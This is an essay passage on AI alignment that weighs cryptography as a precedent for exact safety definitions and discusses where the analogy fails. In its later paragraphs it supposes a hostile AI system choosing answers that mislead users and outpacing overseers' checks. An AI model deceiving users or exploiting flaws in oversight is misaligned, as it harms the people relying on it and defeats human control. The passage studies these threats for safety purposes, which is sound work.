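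The equivalent in alignment would be to define the outcome people want to prevent, then show that no system with certain abilities could cause it, whatever its goals. Safety specifications have roughly this form. Cryptography therefore supports defining harm more than it supports defining goals, even though it looks like the most favorable precedent for exact definitions.

Cryptography supports the case for definitions mainly when developers need to contain a system that might be hostile. Cryptographers can't choose what eavesdroppers are like, but AI developers can try to train systems without harmful goals. Wentworth wants a definition of goals partly so that developers can inspect a trained system for unwanted ones. Cryptographers don't inspect eavesdroppers' minds, so their experience doesn't show whether a definition would help with that. Shlegeris also points out in *Worst-case thinking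 in AI alignment* that the training process isn't an adversary.

Shlegeris adds that assuming someone is always listening helps a cryptographer even if she finds no method that works, because she learns that something other than cryptography has to keep eavesdroppers away. Similarly, AI developers who can't make a system safe to use near a power grid have at least learned that they should not use it there.

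### Where cryptography is a poor guide

The encryption game is exact because messages are strings of bits and the referee, who flipped the coin, always knows the right answer. A developer could write a similar game for a medical chatbot, in which the chatbot loses if its advice harms a patient, but the referee would need to know what would have happened to the patient without the advice. Doctors might disagree about that, and the harm might take years to appear.

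The eavesdropper in the game also sees only the encrypted text, but attackers have learned secrets from how long a real device takes to do a calculation, how much power it uses and what radio signals it gives off. Koblitz and Menezes suggest that looking for a formal model of all such leaks is hopeless, and that engineers have to deal with them case by case. An AI agent with an email account, a budget and permission to run programs can affect the world in far more ways than a cipher can leak a message. Developers could remove most of these abilities, but they are the reason people use agents.

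A cipher can hide everything from an eavesdropper and still be useful, because the message is for somebody else. But an AI system, even one that can only answer questions, is useful only if the people it might harm can read its answers. A hundred yes-or-no questions can be answered in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways, and a hostile system could choose one that misleads its users. Dalrymple's tiebreakers would leave the system only one acceptable answer, but they work only for tasks that people can specify exactly.

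Public-key encryption also gives the receiver a large advantage over the attacker. A receiver who knows the factors of a long number can decrypt a message in moments, while an attacker without them might need longer than the age of the universe. The people overseeing an AI system have no comparable advantage over it. They hold its weights, but they can't yet read most of what the weights encode, and a more capable system may be better at finding flaws in their checks than they are at fixing them.
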